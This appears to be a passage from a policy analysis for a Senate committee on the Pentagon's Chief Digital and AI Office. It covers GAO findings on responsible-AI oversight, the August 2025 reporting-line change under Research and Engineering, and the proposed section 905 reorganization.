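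The division's job was to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring, and to simplify policy. GAO identified two other parts of the CDAO that also had significant roles in responsible AI, a policy branch and a branch for developing capabilities. With seven positions vacant, the division had three staff, less than a third of the number the department had thought necessary. Officials told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill the vacancies during the restructuring that followed the office's move under Research and Engineering.

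Coordination had also lapsed. The Responsible AI Working Council, where staff from across the department discuss common problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The Joint Staff, for instance, had trouble coordinating tasks from the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI. The council still has no charter setting how often it must meet, and GAO warned that its meetings could lapse again.

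The 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks and assigned them to particular organizations, so outsiders can count what the department has finished. The 2023 strategy had no comparable list. The CDAO's records showed 29 of the 2022 plan's tasks incomplete in April 2026, almost four years after the plan came out. The count does not show how important each unfinished task is.

GAO also surveyed ten components, including the military services, Cyber Command and two intelligence agencies, about one AI project each. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or had started to. But four respondents said none of their project's requirements matched the department's responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, EconoTimes reported. A Marine Corps respondent said responsible AI tools were not available on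 classified systems. An Air Force respondent said companies did not reveal enough about the data and algorithms behind their models.

The results are useful as examples of problems to look for, but ten projects are too few to show how common those problems are across the department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and probably had more. The survey closed on 14 August 2025, the same day as the memo that moved the office, so it can't show whether the move made oversight better or worse.

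GAO recommended that the CDAO write a charter for the working council and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both by email, but in late October GAO still listed both as open, with no completion date. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier AI recommendations, including those on the workforce. The committee could add that order to an NDAA, with a deadline that would still apply if Stanley left.

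## Whom the office reports to: the 2025 move and the Senate's 2026 proposal

Stanley could not carry out such an order on his own authority. Since August 2025 the head of the office has reported to Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who has full command of the office and can decide which of its requests go to more senior officials.

Suppose the CDAO wants money for the War Data Platform and the Navy wants the same money for its own database. Before the move, the CDAO could take the dispute straight to the deputy secretary, who runs the department day to day. Now the CDAO has to persuade Michael first. Michael is also responsible for hypersonics, quantum technology and directed energy, and may not want to take up the dispute. If he does, he brings more rank to it than the CDAO would.

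Michael can also overrule the CDAO, whom Hicks had made the equal of Michael's predecessor in 2022. He can't cancel the CDAO's legal right to other components' data. But the law doesn't require the CDAO to use that right, so Michael could presumably tell Stanley not to seek a particular service's data.

### The memo of August 2025

Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the move, effective immediately, in a memo dated 14 August 2025. He gave Michael's office "authority, direction, and control" over the CDAO, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon’s AI enterprise*. Feinberg wanted one official in charge of AI strategy, development and use, and closer ties between research and deployment. He also wanted to settle who would run and pay for the large AI platforms in the long term, and to simplify management "while preserving statutory responsibilities".

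Feinberg had to preserve those responsibilities, since a memo can't cancel duties that Congress has assigned. He could change the reporting line more easily. Hicks had cited section 238 when she made the office a direct report, but the Congressional Research Service lists fixing the reporting line in law among the options still open to Congress, and does not suggest that Feinberg needed a vote in Congress. The CDAO's own announcement six days later (2025) repeated much of the memo's wording and gave no further reasons.

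Feinberg set Michael three main tasks:

| Task | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a new AI strategy | 60 days (13 October 2025) | Hegseth issued one in January 2026 |
| Recommend changes to the office's charter | 90 or 120 days (12 November or 12 December 2025) | No new charter appears to be public |
| Recommend a future for Advana and Maven | 120 days (12 December 2025) | The office kept both |

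Press accounts differ on the charter's deadline. DefenseScoop gives 120 days, while Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it’s ‘demoting AI’* gives three months.

The strategy came out about three months after its deadline, though Michael may have delivered a draft sooner. Feinberg had asked for projects with accountable leaders, and Hegseth's strategy gave the CDAO seven to lead. GenAI.mil, which offers staff commercial generative AI and started with Google's Gemini, was the first to reach users, Federal News Network reported. Another project, Agent Network, is meant to put AI agents into command systems such as Maven. The others cover human-machine teams, simulation, intelligence, deterrence and office work.

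The charter matters more to the committee, because it sets out powers that the department can rewrite without Congress. It lets the office make policy, do research and buy things, functions the Pentagon normally divides among three under secretaries, according to Breaking Defense. Michael could have recommended anything from changing the name in the reporting clause to removing whole functions. If the 2024 charter is still in effect, the office's official list of powers is older than its current reporting line.

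Feinberg also told the CDAO to give Michael cost estimates and workforce data for Advana and Maven. The office was therefore helping with a review that could have taken away its two largest programs. Advana became the three-part War Data Platform. In 2026 the department's leaders ordered that Maven become a program of record, a formal program with a lasting place in the budget. That should help the committee, since programs of record are usually easier to find in budget documents. Vincent still described Maven as part of the office in November.

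### The case against the move

Critics argue that direct access to the deputy secretary gives the office influence. They say that putting an under secretary in between takes that influence away and makes AI a lower priority for the whole department.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who led Project Maven and then the JAIC, told Breaking Defense that when an organization loses its direct line, "the message to the force is loud and clear: This isn't a priority." He thought the force would get that message whatever the Pentagon's leaders intended. The Congressional Research Service also called the move "an effective demotion".

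Direct access to the deputy secretary probably gives the CDAO more influence, because the deputy can give orders to the services and the CDAO can't. But it did not solve the office's problems under Hicks. The charter was more than two years late, and internal documents that DefenseScoop obtained in May 2023 suggested some staff were deeply unhappy with their leaders. The office had also lost many senior and technical people in the months before Feinberg's memo, so the move can't explain all of its later vacancies.

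How much influence the office loses by reporting through an extra layer depends on the person in that layer. An under secretary who cares about AI can argue for it with more rank than the CDAO had. Shanahan worried more specifically about the combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. They had tested and used the office's tools, and the memo did not address what would happen to those ties.

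AI could remain a priority even if the office lost influence, because the services might pursue it on their own. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon policy official, told Breaking Defense that the result would depend on whether AI had "achieved escape velocity" in the services. He doubted that it had, because he thought the department had been too slow to adopt AI widely. Shanahan said the reorganization would make more sense if adoption were much further along. Both seem to have objected more to the timing than to the structure.

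### The case for the move

Hicks had made Research and Engineering responsible for research and the CDAO responsible for putting it to use. Supporters of the move argue that if one official runs both offices, nobody has to negotiate the handover between them. They also argue that the CDAO can rely on the under secretary's administrative staff, which leaves its own people more time to deliver tools.

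Andy Mapes, then the acting principal deputy, defended the move along these lines in May 2026, telling Federal News Network that the office no longer had to maintain its own business office and could concentrate on "delivering capability to the warfighter". He also said the move had made AI more prominent. Michael had cut the Pentagon's list of critical technology areas from 14 to six and kept AI on it, which Mapes saw as a strong signal to the department.

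Mapes was describing his own boss's reorganization, so his praise is weak evidence by itself. The business office is a believable example, but it concerns overhead and doesn't help the committee judge whether the CDAO now wins more or fewer arguments with the services.

A former official who spoke anonymously to Breaking Defense welcomed the move if it meant that AI was becoming a normal part of the department's work, as it already was in industry. But the official said that putting AI under research seemed to "fly in the face" of the need to deploy it quickly and widely.

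### What has happened since

The supporters have mostly been right about speed. The office launched GenAI.mil within months of the move, and Vincent reports that use of Maven and investment in it surged across the military in 2026. Hegseth made AI one of his main themes. Shanahan's fear that the force would stop seeing AI as a priority looks wrong so far.

It is much harder to credit the reporting line for this. Hegseth and Feinberg wanted AI quickly and might have got it just as fast if the CDAO had reported to Feinberg. The large Alpha-1 request for fiscal 2026 is not evidence either way, because the Pentagon made it before the move. A secretary's personal interest can also make up for a weak reporting line. The critics' argument will get a fairer test if a later secretary cares less about AI.

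The office's oversight work has done worse, since the Responsible AI Division did not expect to fill its seven vacancies during the restructuring after the move. An under secretary under orders to "accelerate, not impede" the fielding of AI has little reason to prioritize filling them. The committee should probably worry more about these vacancies than about the office's prestige, since the division's staff are supposed to catch problems before senators hear of them.

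### The Defense Innovation Unit's direct line

Congress responded to a similar argument about the Defense Innovation Unit in section 913 of the fiscal 2024 NDAA, which made the unit's director report directly to the Secretary "without intervening authority". The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could consider the same arrangement for the CDAO.

The unit's early experience under Research and Engineering supports the critics, although the only evidence is a few officials' reported opinions. Its more recent experience makes a legal remedy look less reliable. When Hegseth reorganized the Pentagon's innovation offices in early 2026, he put Michael in charge of all of them. According to the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem*, the unit would be "operationally aligned" under Michael in a single system with the CDAO and the research agency DARPA.

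Hicks had used the same phrase in 2021 for the Chief Data Officer, whose reporting line she could not legally change. Hegseth probably chose it for the same reason. The unit's director can presumably still go to Hegseth, but Michael now seems to give much of the direction. Whether this arrangement complies with section 913 depends on whether Michael can overrule the director, which is unclear from the department's statement.

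If Congress gave the CDAO a direct reporting line, the Pentagon could respond in the same way. The committee would have a better chance of enforcing that line if it also withheld some money until the department showed who was actually giving the office its orders.

### Section 905 and a new under secretary

The committee chose a different arrangement in its fiscal 2027 bill. Section 905, in the bill text on BillSponsor, would create a Senate-confirmed Under Secretary of Defense for Cyber, Information, and Networks. The under secretary would also serve as the CIO and as the Principal Cyber Advisor, who oversees the readiness of the military's cyber forces. The CDAO would be part of the under secretary's office and "report directly to the Under Secretary".

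Section 905 would move the CDAO but leave it one layer below the deputy secretary, so it would not undo what Shanahan objected to. It would partly restore the 2018 arrangement, in which the JAIC was under the CIO, though an under secretary has more standing than the CIO had then. The main difference is that title 10 would set the reporting line, so a deputy secretary could not change it by memo.

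The CDAO could gain a more useful ally in the new under secretary, who would take over the CIO's annual review of network budgets, along with a similar review of cyber budgets. Neither review explicitly covers AI, but the services would have a reason to stay on good terms with the CDAO's boss. But the under secretary would also set the department's policy and "investment priorities" for AI and data, so the CDAO could end up carrying out someone else's decisions. Section 905 leaves the Governing Council in place, and the CDAO would still chair a body that includes the CDAO's own superior.

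Section 905 is vague about whether the office itself would move. It would transfer the functions, staff and assets of the CIO and the Principal Cyber Advisor to the new under secretary, but it has no such clause for the CDAO. The officer would clearly move. Maven, the War Data Platform and most of the staff presumably would too, but the Pentagon could dispute that. The Secretary would have to send Congress an organizational chart and any recommendations by 31 January 2028.

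The changes would take effect on 20 January 2029, when the next presidential term begins. Section 904, which rearranges other senior posts on the same date, lets the Secretary act earlier, but Section 905 does not. The office could therefore stay under Michael for the rest of Trump's term, and until 2029 Feinberg could move it again with another memo.

Committee staff explained the proposal mainly in terms of cyber operations. One staff member told reporters there were "frictions and gaps" between the CIO, who protects the department's networks, and the Principal Cyber Advisor, according to DefenseScoop's *SASC proposes reorganization of Pentagon's IT, cyber leadership*. Another said adding the CDAO would help bring AI into cyber operations, and that the office would remain a separate entity under the new official.

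This is a good argument for merging the two cyber posts but a weak one for moving the CDAO. Maven combines intelligence for commanders, and the War Data Platform supports the audit, so neither is mainly a cyber program. The committee could make a better case by pointing to infrastructure, since both programs depend on networks and cloud services that the CIO oversees.

### The House bill and the negotiations

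The House Armed Services Committee's bill would give the Pentagon more discretion. It would direct the department to review its cyber and information technology work and reorganize it "as needed" to reduce duplication, DefenseScoop reported. Negotiators could easily compromise by keeping the report that section 905 requires and dropping the new post.

The Senate committee approved its bill 18 to 9, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones*. That was much closer than the previous year's 26 to 1. But Senator Tim Kaine, who voted no, objected to the war with Iran, so the vote is a poor measure of support for section 905.

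In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's version. On 4 December, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that leaders might release the defense package within days. It was still unclear then whether the package would include section 905.

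The Senate bill would also put pressure on Michael, the CDAO's current boss, by limiting his travel funds under sections 217 and 219. According to Field, the bill contains many travel restrictions that last until officials meet objectives. It is unclear whether either restriction on Michael relates to the CDAO. But the committee could also restrict travel funds to get something from the office, and since the 2025 move Michael has been the obvious official to restrict. Under section 905, that official would be the new under secretary.

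### What the new name changes

The office stayed under Michael when it was renamed in November 2026. It got a new logo, web address and social media accounts, and put its purchasing and partnership portals on one site, Newsroom America reported. Trump's order covers official correspondence, websites, reports and job titles. Vincent points out that researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that surpass human intelligence, so the renaming does not mark a technical advance.

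Trump's order can't change the names in statutes. Section 1521 still gives the right to data, and the chair of the Governing Council, to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, so the department still needs someone who legally holds that post. That is easy while one person runs the office under both names. If a later secretary gave the titles to two people, the legal powers would presumably stay with the holder of the older title.

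Section 905 also uses the old title because the committee wrote the section before the renaming. If Congress passes it unchanged, title 10 will contain a name that the Pentagon has just dropped. In June the committee adopted a measure, which the Pentagon supported, to make "Department of War" the department's legal name, so it is not opposed to new names in principle.

The redesigned website has done more practical harm than the name because it no longer describes the office's structure or current priorities. Pentagon spokespersons did not give Vincent an updated organizational chart. Savan Kong, formerly the department's chief experience officer, told Vincent that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". The committee's staff can ask the Pentagon for a chart, but contractors and military users, who might otherwise warn senators about problems, can no longer look up who is responsible.

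### The committee from January 2027

Jack Reed of Rhode Island, now the committee's top Democrat, will lead it in the new Congress, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026). He will replace Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, after Democrats gained nine Senate seats in November. Adam Smith will again chair the House Armed Services Committee, which he led from 2019 to 2023.

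Reed said in June that the fiscal 2027 bill would make Hegseth more accountable to Congress, and that he would keep fighting to improve it. Breaking Defense reported that amendments for stricter oversight of the Pentagon's leaders failed in the committee that month. Such amendments would have a better chance under a Democratic majority, though Trump could veto the final bill.

If section 905 becomes law, Reed's committee will receive the Pentagon's reorganization plan almost a year before the new post exists. That would give the committee time to use another NDAA to decide what happens to Maven and the office's staff. If negotiators drop the section, Reed can propose it again for fiscal 2028 or try to have the CDAO report directly to the deputy secretary again.
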